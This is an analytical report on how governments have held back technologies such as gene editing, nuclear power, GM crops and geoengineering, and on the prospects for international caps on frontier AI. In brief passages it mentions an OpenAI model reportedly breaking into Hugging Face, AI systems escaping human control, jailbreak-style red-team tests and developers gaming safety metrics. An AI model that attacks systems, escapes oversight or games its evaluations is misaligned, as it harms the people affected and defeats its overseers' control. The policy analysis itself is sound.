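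President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning, and other governments took similar steps. Karpf also stresses the ordinary routines of science, under which a university team would have had to deceive its ethics board and every member would have risked their career. Dolly had taken 277 attempts, so they would have run that risk for a procedure that would probably fail. Governments tried to write a worldwide treaty, but they disagreed about whether it should also ban cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the United Nations settled for a nonbinding declaration. Few people wanted a clone, so people gave up very little by not developing human cloning.

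Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants inherit, is a harder test because it is technically easier and could prevent disease. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to protect them from HIV. He was sentenced to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). China later changed its civil and criminal codes to forbid implanting edited embryos.

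A 2020 survey of 96 countries, which Zou and colleagues cite, found that 70 had policies against using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and none allowed it. A regional treaty, the Oviedo Convention of 1997, binds some European countries, but the United States, China and Britain never joined it. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports an earlier survey of 39 countries, in which 25 had bans in law and four had bans in guidelines, which are easier to change and harder to enforce.

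The consensus did not stop He Jiankui, but it made him an outcast, and nobody is known to have implanted edited embryos since his experiment. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by screening embryos, so editing would currently help only a few.

That restraint is now weakening. In 2021 the main professional society for stem cell research moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted", and South Africa's 2024 guidelines are more encouraging than other countries'. The entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her plans for a company to edit embryos. The company closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, according to Undark (2026), and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. Origin hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). A rival startup, Preventive, has looked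 for places with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates (Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, *Build-A-Baby*).

### Nuclear power

Countries have made different choices about nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima. France gets most of its electricity from reactors, and China is building more of them than any other country. The governments that turned away from nuclear power did so in response to the same accidents, without an agreement between them.

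*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, from AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, estimates the losses from such choices at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year in countries that held back. Most of the deaths are from air pollution from the coal that people burned instead.

Safety rules made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). Construction also declined because demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis and gas later became cheap. Until about 1970, the cost of new nuclear capacity had fallen by a constant fraction each time the world's total doubled. When companies built fewer plants, they stopped learning how to build them cheaply, and high costs gave them another reason not to build.

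None of this has to be permanent. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to phase out nuclear power and repealed it in 2025.

### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996, and farmers worldwide now grow them on roughly 200 million hectares. The European Union stopped approving new ones in 1998 and resumed only in 2004. European farmers still grow just one commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain. Europe has mostly held back from planting GM crops, but it still imports large amounts of GM soybeans to feed its livestock.

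A treaty, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, lets countries refuse imports of living GM organisms but doesn't require them to. Imitation and trade did more to hold back GM crops. Several African governments adopted Europe's caution, partly because they sold food there, and in 2002 Zambia turned away American GM maize during a food shortage.

The economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22 percent on average and farmers' profits by 68 percent, with larger gains in developing countries. Europe was rich enough to do without those gains, but poorer countries that copied its restrictions gave up more.

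### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight, for example with fine particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that its benefits could be $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion, so the benefits would be at least 100 times the cost. Unlike cutting emissions, it is something a single rich country could pay for alone, but no country has done so.

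Scientists were the main obstacle. Most avoided the subject until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers grew more than twentyfold. Outdoor experiments are still rare. Harvard researchers gave up a planned experiment in 2024, three years after objections from the Indigenous Saami people stopped an equipment test in Sweden. Opponents argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but AI Impacts points out that the evidence is missing partly because opponents have blocked even small experiments.

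Governments have done little together to restrict geoengineering beyond a nonbinding request in 2010, under the UN's biodiversity convention, to avoid it. An American startup, Make Sunsets, went ahead with small balloon launches, and Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after learning that some had taken place on its territory.

This case is weaker than the huge estimated benefits suggest, because those benefits are for the middle of the century. Damage from warming is still fairly low, so AI Impacts isn't surprised that nobody has acted yet. The world has so far mainly missed out on knowledge it could have gained.

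### How rules converge

Scientists in different countries read the same journals and want the respect of the same colleagues, so a professional norm can spread between countries faster than a law. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (2018) reviews statements on heritable editing from organisations in Europe, the Americas, Japan, China, Australia and elsewhere, most of which opposed it for the time being. Governments that consult these organisations are likely to adopt similar rules, even if their values differ. However, Rosemann, Balen and colleagues (2019), in *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, stress that attitudes and regulations still differ widely.

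Regulators everywhere also face similar incentives. People blame them for approving something harmful, but few notice when they block something useful. AI Impacts uses these incentives to explain why researchers did not deliberately infect volunteers to test a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines tested by slower methods.

Liability can give companies a reason to heed foreign rules that their own government doesn't impose. In 2006 traces of an unapproved GM rice turned up in American harvests. Foreign buyers rejected American rice, and Bayer, which owned the company that had developed the strain, agreed in 2011 to pay farmers up to $750 million. Concern about foreign buyers also helped persuade Monsanto to shelve a GM wheat in 2004.

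Public alarm also spreads, but it is hard to steer. Chernobyl was a strong argument for safer reactor designs, but AI Impacts notes that much of the public took it as a reason to abolish reactors.

### Barnett's view

The researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) thinks governments regulate frightening new technologies by default. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), he objects to scenarios in which society ignores AI until it is too late. Politicians, scientists and the press were already reacting strongly to language models that had done little harm, and he expected rules to become stricter and wider as systems became more powerful and people became more afraid. He gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements to test the most powerful models for deception.

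He worried that governments would regulate badly. The American copyright law of 1998, for example, made it illegal to bypass digital locks even for people who infringed no copyright, and some critics think it discouraged security research around the world.

One of Barnett's main pieces of evidence was President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation shows that early concern can be reversed, though it doesn't refute a forecast about 2035. Barnett's argument is also about national regulation. If every government regulates by default, the result may be only a patchwork of national rules.

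Barnett himself doesn't expect governments to give up AI. He later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago quotes Mechanize's essay on why the future of AI is "already written". According to the essay, governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology that offers overwhelming economic or military advantages, but they can't forgo it. Mechanize thinks nuclear energy was easy to restrain because people could burn coal or gas instead. It considers nuclear weapons the better test because nothing else could do what they do, and many countries built them.

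Drago replies that this claim can't be proved wrong, because Mechanize can always say that a technology nobody built must not have offered a decisive advantage. That objection is fair against the broadest version of the claim, but the narrower point about substitutes fits most of the cases here, since Europe could import soybeans and couples could screen embryos.

### Would the same restraint work for frontier AI?

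Grace and Maas searched for technologies that people held back, so their cases don't show how often this happens. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of tempting but frightening technologies, which nobody has counted. Fifty cases of restraint would be half of 100 such technologies but only 5 percent of 1,000.

Nuclear weapons programmes are an exception, because researchers have tried to list them all. Maas counts between 31 and 38 that states undertook or considered. Ten states built their own weapons, so roughly seven in ten programmes stopped short. But treaties, alliances and threats explain some of this restraint, and the ten included both the United States and the Soviet Union. If a frontier AI race depends on the two leading powers, a high rate of restraint among other states is not very reassuring.

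Slowing a technology is also much easier than stopping it. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and the next year they agreed on safety guidelines at Asilomar in California. By 1982 American patients could get insulin from engineered bacteria. A pause like that would satisfy people who want time to prepare for powerful AI, but not people who think nobody should build it.

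The technologies also differ in ways that affect how tempting they are and how much one holdout matters.

| Technology | Who gains by going ahead? | How soon? | What could one holdout do to others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited babies | Parents and children | Over a lifetime | Little at first |
| Nuclear power | Utilities and their customers | After years of construction | Risk grows with each reactor |
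| GM crops | Seed companies and farmers | At the next harvest | Little, apart from mixing with exports |
| Solar geoengineering | Much of the world | Within a few years | Change the weather everywhere |
| Frontier AI | Developers and their governments | Within months or a few years | Perhaps cause a global catastrophe |

If a few countries grow GM maize, the others can still keep most of their fields free of it. But AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case even restraint as successful as that over nuclear power would not be enough. Geoengineering is the most encouraging comparison, because one country acting alone could affect the whole world, yet none has made a serious attempt so far. However, a country that built the best AI could keep much of the advantage, whereas one that cooled the planet would share the benefits with its rivals and take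 the blame for every drought.

Military rivalry was weak in all four cases. Grace sees human gene editing as a partial exception, because it could make a country more competitive and hardly any country has pursued it. But a government that started today would have to wait about twenty years for the first edited adults. Maas's military cases show that rivals sometimes hold back without a treaty, though mostly from weapons that would add little to what they already have.

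Jeffrey Heninger, who researched several of the AI Impacts cases, is more hopeful. In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, he argues that ordinary regulation can hold back one industry for about 50 years while the rest of society carries on as before. He also says that innovation tends to cluster in a few places and often doesn't move abroad when regulation crushes it there. One commenter replies that a developer can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, so politicians will find it harder to win support for strict rules than they did with nuclear power. Maas also finds that AI lacks features that made some past technologies easier to hold back, such as a long and uncertain wait for any profitable use. A taboo like the one on geoengineering works best in a young field, and many thousands of people have already built careers in AI.

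### Should progress get the benefit of the doubt?

Some critics think Grace's examples mostly show governments making mistakes. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) argues that innovators should generally be free to proceed because restrictions cause unseen losses. Thierer shares this worry, and the astronomer Martin Rees calls such losses "the hidden cost of saying no". AI Impacts estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million people died during the COVID-19 pandemic because vaccines were not tested early on deliberately infected volunteers.

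Such losses are real but easy to overstate. The American ban on strep A vaccine trials ended about two decades ago, and no vaccine has been licensed since, so the ban may have caused far fewer deaths than the disease's death toll suggests.

Drago replies that people can steer technology without giving up progress. One of his examples is the subsidies that helped make solar and wind power competitive. Karpf adds that people who call a technology inevitable avoid having to show that it is desirable, because they change the question from whether to build it to when.

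A presumption in favour of progress is most convincing when people can correct their mistakes. Farmers can stop planting a crop that turns out badly, but it may be impossible to recall an AI system that has escaped human control. Excessive caution can also be hard to undo, as the loss of skills in building reactors shows. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* recommends making society more resilient to AI's harms instead of restricting what companies release, though it acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience.

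The critics question whether past restraint was wise, but they largely support Grace on how often it happens, since they would have little reason to complain so much about excessive caution if governments seldom held technologies back.

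## What have governments agreed about AI so far, and what could move them further?

Since 2023, governments have made many agreements about AI, mostly on the two lowest rungs of the ladder, where states share information or forbid particular uses. No two governments have yet agreed to limit how powerful an AI system may become.

### Agreements among many countries

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, wrote the first binding treaty devoted to AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. Parties to the treaty promise that their public bodies will use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each government chooses whether to hold private companies to the same rules or use other measures. The treaty exempts national defence.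 It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members.

The convention belongs on the third rung, common standards, but it requires little. European members already had a human rights court and data protection laws, and governments can choose how to apply the convention to companies, so they can ratify it without changing much for their own developers. Members report to a conference that can discuss their conduct but can't punish them. China has not signed the convention.

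In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, both limited to civilian uses. The panel's 40 experts summarise research without prescribing policies, and the dialogue cannot make rules. The assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Seven months later the United States agreed to discuss AI risks with China, so it seems to object to the UN's role more than to exchanging information.

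Governments have also argued at the UN for 13 years about weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva gave experts two years to draft rules, as the Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The conference left open whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding text, and Russia also resists binding rules. The same UN process produced the ban on blinding lasers, but armies gave up little by accepting that ban, and autonomous drones are far more useful to them. The process also works by consensus, so one determined opponent can block a strict text.

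### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments discussed AI within their trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, when Xi visited Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for notifying each other of incidents.

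*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, which is nearly identical except that the American version calls AI "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers. Neither version limits any system or defines what counts as an incident. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though some analysts thought working groups and crisis channels could make relations more durable.

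The channel's usefulness could depend on the missing definition of what must be reported. A broad definition would have required Washington to tell Beijing when the OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, even though an American system had attacked an American company. Without any definition, each government can decide that its own accidents don't qualify. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, finds that the two sides had not settled who judges whether a threat is serious, and that China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

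Chinese negotiators hoped to make progress on such details in November. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests that the two sides could agree on how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. Agreement on the last point would be an advance, because it would oblige governments to talk rather than leave them free to choose. But in November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

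Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called on the two countries to keep the technology under human control. China's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

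The next day Bessent announced an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own target, while the second might allow thousands of them as long as a person had ordered the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

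Neither the US nor China appears to have published an outcome by early December from the AI dialogue they planned for November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. The article, an opinion piece, proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would move them from sharing information towards common standards. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

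| Agreement | Rung | Does it bind? | Who checks? | What has it changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Use bans and common standards | Yes | National regulators and the European Commission | Some practices are illegal, but many duties have not started |
| Council of Europe convention | Common standards | Yes, after ratification | A conference of members | Little so far |
| UN panel and dialogue | Sharing information | No | Nobody | Governments have a shared scientific source |
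| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Sharing information | No | Nobody | Officials have begun to talk |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI | Limits on a use | No | Nobody | Nothing visible |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons | A step towards limits on a use | Undecided | Undecided | Experts will draft rules |

The strongest entry in the table comes from countries that already shared a parliament and a court. The agreements between rivals require them to give up almost nothing.

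### What pulls the other way?

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips for China, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier model. AsiaOne reports that Bessent thinks China has ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own.

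Chip controls could help a future treaty if the United States offered to relax them in exchange for a cap. So far it has not linked the two. Huxiu reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not on the agenda in September. The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, and each success would weaken the choke point that a cap would depend on.

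Bessent also argues that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He says the understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why both leaders could accept it. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes a consultant who expects the two sides to start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, and leave AI and chips for later. Small deals might build trust, but they could also let leaders show progress while avoiding the hard subjects.

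Even the EU has slowed down, amending its AI Act in July 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or borrowers. The first of these duties were due to start in August 2026 and now start in December 2027. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and that ban took effect in December 2026. Governments found it easier to ban one plainly harmful use than to require paperwork for systems throughout the economy.

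The delay shows that a binding rule can be postponed before it changes anything, even when no rival state is involved. Europe has not necessarily abandoned the rules, though. Companies had complained that they could not comply before technical standards were ready, and a later start may lead to better compliance.

### Three plans for going further

The 2025 text of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is the most demanding of the current plans. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitors smaller ones down to 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At $30,000 a chip, that is about $480,000 of hardware, so the treaty would reach far beyond the few leading companies from the start. Hanson predicted that AI rules would grow this broad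 over time. Scher and colleagues make them broad immediately because they expect better methods to make small training runs dangerous.

The ceiling is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Developers could keep selling their existing models but could not train new ones of the same size. This would be a full ban on progress towards superintelligence, the fifth rung of the ladder.

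Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes something milder in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators into their labs. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

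These rules would combine licensing with a weak cap, but they would be joint only if other governments adopted matching ones. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The effect is so small because Anthropic's rivals carry on, which is a strong argument for acting together but also a reason for each company to wait for another to go first. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company seeks in order to hold back its competitors.

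On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a lower number means better prediction. A single number would suit a treaty because everyone could see whether a model was within the limit. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily manipulate it. He also thinks a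 limit on it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. A perplexity limit might therefore affect how developers build powerful systems more than whether they build them.

### How would a pause end?

A plan to hold AI back also needs to specify when the restrictions should end. Finke examined eight treaty regimes, including the nuclear, biological, naval, climate and ozone treaties, and found that none specifies when it has achieved its purpose and should end. They mostly set out how a member may leave early. Few people minded this gap in the case of biological weapons, because nobody expected to want them back. It would matter more for a pause on AI, because most of its supporters want people to have the benefits of more advanced AI once it is safe.

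Exit terms affect whether governments join an agreement and whether they comply with it. Hanson worries that regulators could keep finding reasons to continue a pause, and a state that fears this may refuse even a short one. A government that joins and later changes its mind may cheat if it has no lawful way out.

Finke assumes a treaty that limits the computing power used in training and considers what would have to happen before members raised the limit. He grades the possible conditions on four qualities.

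| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Tracks the real danger? | Easy to verify? | Preserves sovereignty? | Good precedents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create one global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
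| Safety and preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A treaty could raise its limit once AI had become safe enough. That condition tracks the danger best, but it has almost no precedent and is hard to put into words. Members could ask a council of experts to decide, but governments disagree about which dangers matter, and some would see the council as a threat to their independence. They could use a test instead. Finke describes one in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the system's makers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised its limit too early.

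Companies would have a strong reason to satisfy whatever test the treaty named, whether or not their systems became safer. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also manipulate a condition. For example, if the limit could rise only after a period without serious accidents, that person could cause a serious accident.

A fixed end date avoids these arguments, but developers could spend the last months buying chips and preparing to race. The treaty's default would also matter a great deal, because a single member could end the treaty if extending it required unanimous agreement, or prolong it if ending it did. The leader and its followers might well disagree about whether to extend it. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China. A follower could probably close that gap early in a long pause by building up to the limit while the leader waited. After that, the country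 with more chips would have more to gain from ending the pause, whatever the danger.

Finke recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could leave early after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest known construction of a frontier data centre, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider suddenly caught up.

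Four months' notice is short compared with the two years required by the Washington Naval Treaty, though a battleship took far longer to build than a data centre. One member's notice of withdrawal could also start the race that an AI treaty was meant to prevent, because every other member would begin preparing immediately. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no one outside the treaty could build frontier AI.

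He also points out that a limit on computing power doesn't stop progress, because data and methods keep improving. An organisation managing the limit would therefore need the power to lower it, not just raise it, and governments may find that power harder to accept than the original limit.

### Does it take a shock?

Many people who expect little from governments today think an accident could change that. Writers on AI call an accident a "warning shot" if it reveals a danger without being the final catastrophe. The researcher Oliver Guest uses a broader term, "risk awareness moment", for a point after which concern is high enough to make extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. Such a moment might follow an accident, a scientific demonstration or a gradual change of opinion.

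History gives the idea some support. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of it leading to nuclear war at one in three or more. The two governments agreed on a direct hotline in June 1963 and on a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water that August. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty requiring members to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them.

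In both cases governments moved fastest on communication. The test ban did more, but negotiators had been working on it since 1958, and it still allowed underground tests, which would have required inspections to monitor. Both countries went on building weapons. On this evidence, a shock makes an incident channel much more likely and a strict cap somewhat more likely.

The events of 2026 look similar so far. Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The governments responded within weeks, but only with an incident channel and a dialogue.

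A chatbot's error may also have brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese cargo ship. Huxiu relays a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot to study the ship, which was in the Middle East, and that the chatbot misidentified its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons bound for Iran. The boarding operation had begun when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and found it baseless. CNN published the story two days before the September talks. Neither government has connected the two, and one news story is unlikely to explain talks between such large delegations. But if CNN's account is accurate, both governments could want to prevent accidents like this one without giving up any AI.

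### The lesson of risky virus research

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that warning shots probably wouldn't change much. His evidence was the weak response to COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people and showed everyone what an escaped virus could do, yet governments did not agree to stop research that makes viruses more infectious or deadly to learn how a pandemic might begin. Few people profit from this research, and governments fund much of it. If governments couldn't ban something so easy to give up, Soares reasoned, they would not ban AI research, which has vast sums of money behind it.

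One reply is that COVID-19 was an unclear warning. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals, so defenders of the research could say it had nothing to do with the pandemic. If an AI system were caught causing harm, its role would be harder to deny. But people could still dispute it, because, as Finke observes, it may be unclear whether to attribute an incident to an AI system or to its user, owner or maker.

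Governments also did more than the objection implies. The United States stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014, after its own laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and resumed in 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to funding for dangerous experiments in China and other countries with weak oversight, and a pause at home until officials had written a new policy. Although the 2014 accidents caused no outbreak, they led to a pause, perhaps because nobody could doubt where they had happened. This suggests that a small accident with a clear cause can prompt more government action than a disaster whose cause is disputed.

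However, these were national decisions about public money. The pandemic agreement that World Health Organization members adopted in 2025 doesn't ban the experiments. Soares's objection is therefore still a strong reason to doubt that a shock will produce joint rules by itself, but a weaker reason to expect leaders to ignore AI. Presidents have held summits about AI but never about virus research, and the money and power at stake in AI attract attention as well as resistance.

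A shock could also make things worse. Hiroshima led to the Baruch Plan, but it also led Stalin to speed up work on a Soviet bomb. If a Chinese model carried out a devastating cyberattack, Americans who share Bessent's view would conclude that they needed a bigger lead. An accident is more likely to help if it makes both governments afraid of the technology itself, as a system that escaped from its developers might.

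Preparation affects how governments respond to such a moment. They were able to write the nuclear notification treaty in five months partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already issued voluntary guidelines on the subject. Draft treaties and tested verification methods could similarly help governments reach an agreement on AI quickly. Even with a good draft ready, leaders would still have to want a treaty after their initial alarm had faded.

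### Upheaval at home

Changes inside a country may also make agreements possible. In a 2026 book, Jane Vaynman finds that domestic political upheaval can enable arms control between enemies because it makes a rival's intentions harder to predict. A government that is sure its rival is hostile sees little point in a deal, but one that is unsure has more to gain from an agreement that reveals what the other side is doing. Gorbachev's rise, which came before the missile inspections of 1987, fits this pattern.

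The present positions of Washington and Beijing on AI could change. Trump's party lost ground in the November 2026 midterm elections, and a new president will take office in January 2029. A new government might want an AI deal or might cancel an existing one.

The present understandings depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Ng reports that in Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that their countries would stay out of trouble while both men remained in office. A cap would have to outlast their time in office, but the 2015 Iran deal did not survive the next American administration.

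## Which AI futures does the evidence make more or less likely?

A forecaster can estimate the odds of a cap on AI by looking at how often similar efforts have succeeded. The answer can range from almost never to almost always, depending on which cases count as similar (the reference class).

| Reference class | What happened | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons programmes | About seven in ten stopped short of a weapon | The United States and the Soviet Union both built one, and a cap on AI depends on the leading powers |
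| Treaties outside trade and finance | No measurable intended effect on average | An average can hide successes, and few of the treaties concern technology |
| General-purpose technologies | Governments have never jointly capped the development of one | Governments had little reason to try |
| Technologies that people held back without a treaty | All of them slowed or stopped, at least for a time | Researchers listed them because somebody had held them back |

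A record with no successes doesn't make success impossible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of success adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If governments had tried and failed to cap ten general-purpose technologies, the rule would give them a 1 in 12 chance (about 8 percent) of capping the next. But nobody tried to cap electricity, and with no attempts on record the rule gives 50 percent, which only means there is no evidence either way.

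No past technology has combined AI's breadth, the rivalry over it and the fear that it could cause a catastrophe. Forecasters therefore have to work out which features made earlier technologies easy or hard to control, and which of those features AI shares.

### Which earlier technologies does AI resemble?

Vermeer compares four technologies on features that affect how well governments can control them. The entries for genetic engineering describe the field in the 1970s.

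| Technology | Serious safety or security risks? | Civilian and military uses? | Hard for newcomers to compete? | Physical parts to control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

How AI develops will determine which of these is the best guide. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, Vermeer thinks nuclear institutions may be a useful model. If it poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he warns against repeating the encryption controls and prefers norms that researchers help write, as in genetic engineering.

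Frontier AI is currently most like nuclear technology, because few developers can afford to build it and they all need advanced chips. A model that anyone can download is more like encryption. A capability limited to frontier models can become widely available within a year or two, as costs fall or a developer publishes a model. As AI systems age, the history of encryption therefore becomes a better guide to controlling them than nuclear history is.

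Vermeer also thinks a pause on AI research is unlikely to succeed without consensus about the risks. Many signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause ignored it. The biologists who paused some of their experiments in 1974 were a small group who agreed on a narrow technical danger. Vermeer thinks an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risks could create a similar consensus about AI.

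Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight features and judges it harder to control on most of them. AI has great economic and military value, and the same models and chips serve both uses. Leading in AI also brings prestige rather than the disgrace that comes with using poison gas. Armies that gave up gas still had conventional weapons, but Dasdan sees no close substitute for AI.

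Governments may also have less time to regulate AI than they had with chemical and nuclear weapons. They banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, ten years after the first large-scale attack, and agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after Hiroshima. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe the first time somebody deployed it, governments would have to agree on rules before that deployment.

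The small number of frontier developers and chip suppliers makes AI look easier to control than nuclear technology. But hidden chips would be harder to detect than hidden uranium because they give off no radiation, and publishing a trained model has no nuclear equivalent.

Dasdan acknowledges that the grades are his own judgement. Three of the eight features also overlap heavily: AI's strategic value, the convergence of its military and economic roles, and the difficulty of separating civilian from military use. All three follow largely from AI being a general-purpose technology, so they aren't independent reasons for pessimism.

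In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. She finds the comparison useful even where the two differ, because it can show which policies would not work for AI. That helps people design a treaty but not calculate its odds, because the nuclear age happened only once and we can't know how often it would have turned out the same way.

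Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. On this view, leaders' beliefs matter at least as much as the technology's features.

### Five steps to an effective cap

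A forecaster can also break success into steps. For an effective cap to be in force in 2035, the leading powers must want one, agree on its terms, cover enough of the technology, comply, and keep complying. The numbers are illustrative, and each applies only if the earlier steps succeed.

| Step | Without a shock | After a shock |
|---|---|---|
| The leading powers want a cap | 50% | 90% |
| They agree on one | 50% | 70% |
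| It covers enough of the technology | 50% | 60% |
| They comply | 60% | 70% |
| They keep at it | 60% | 70% |
| **All five** | **4.5%** | **18.5%** |

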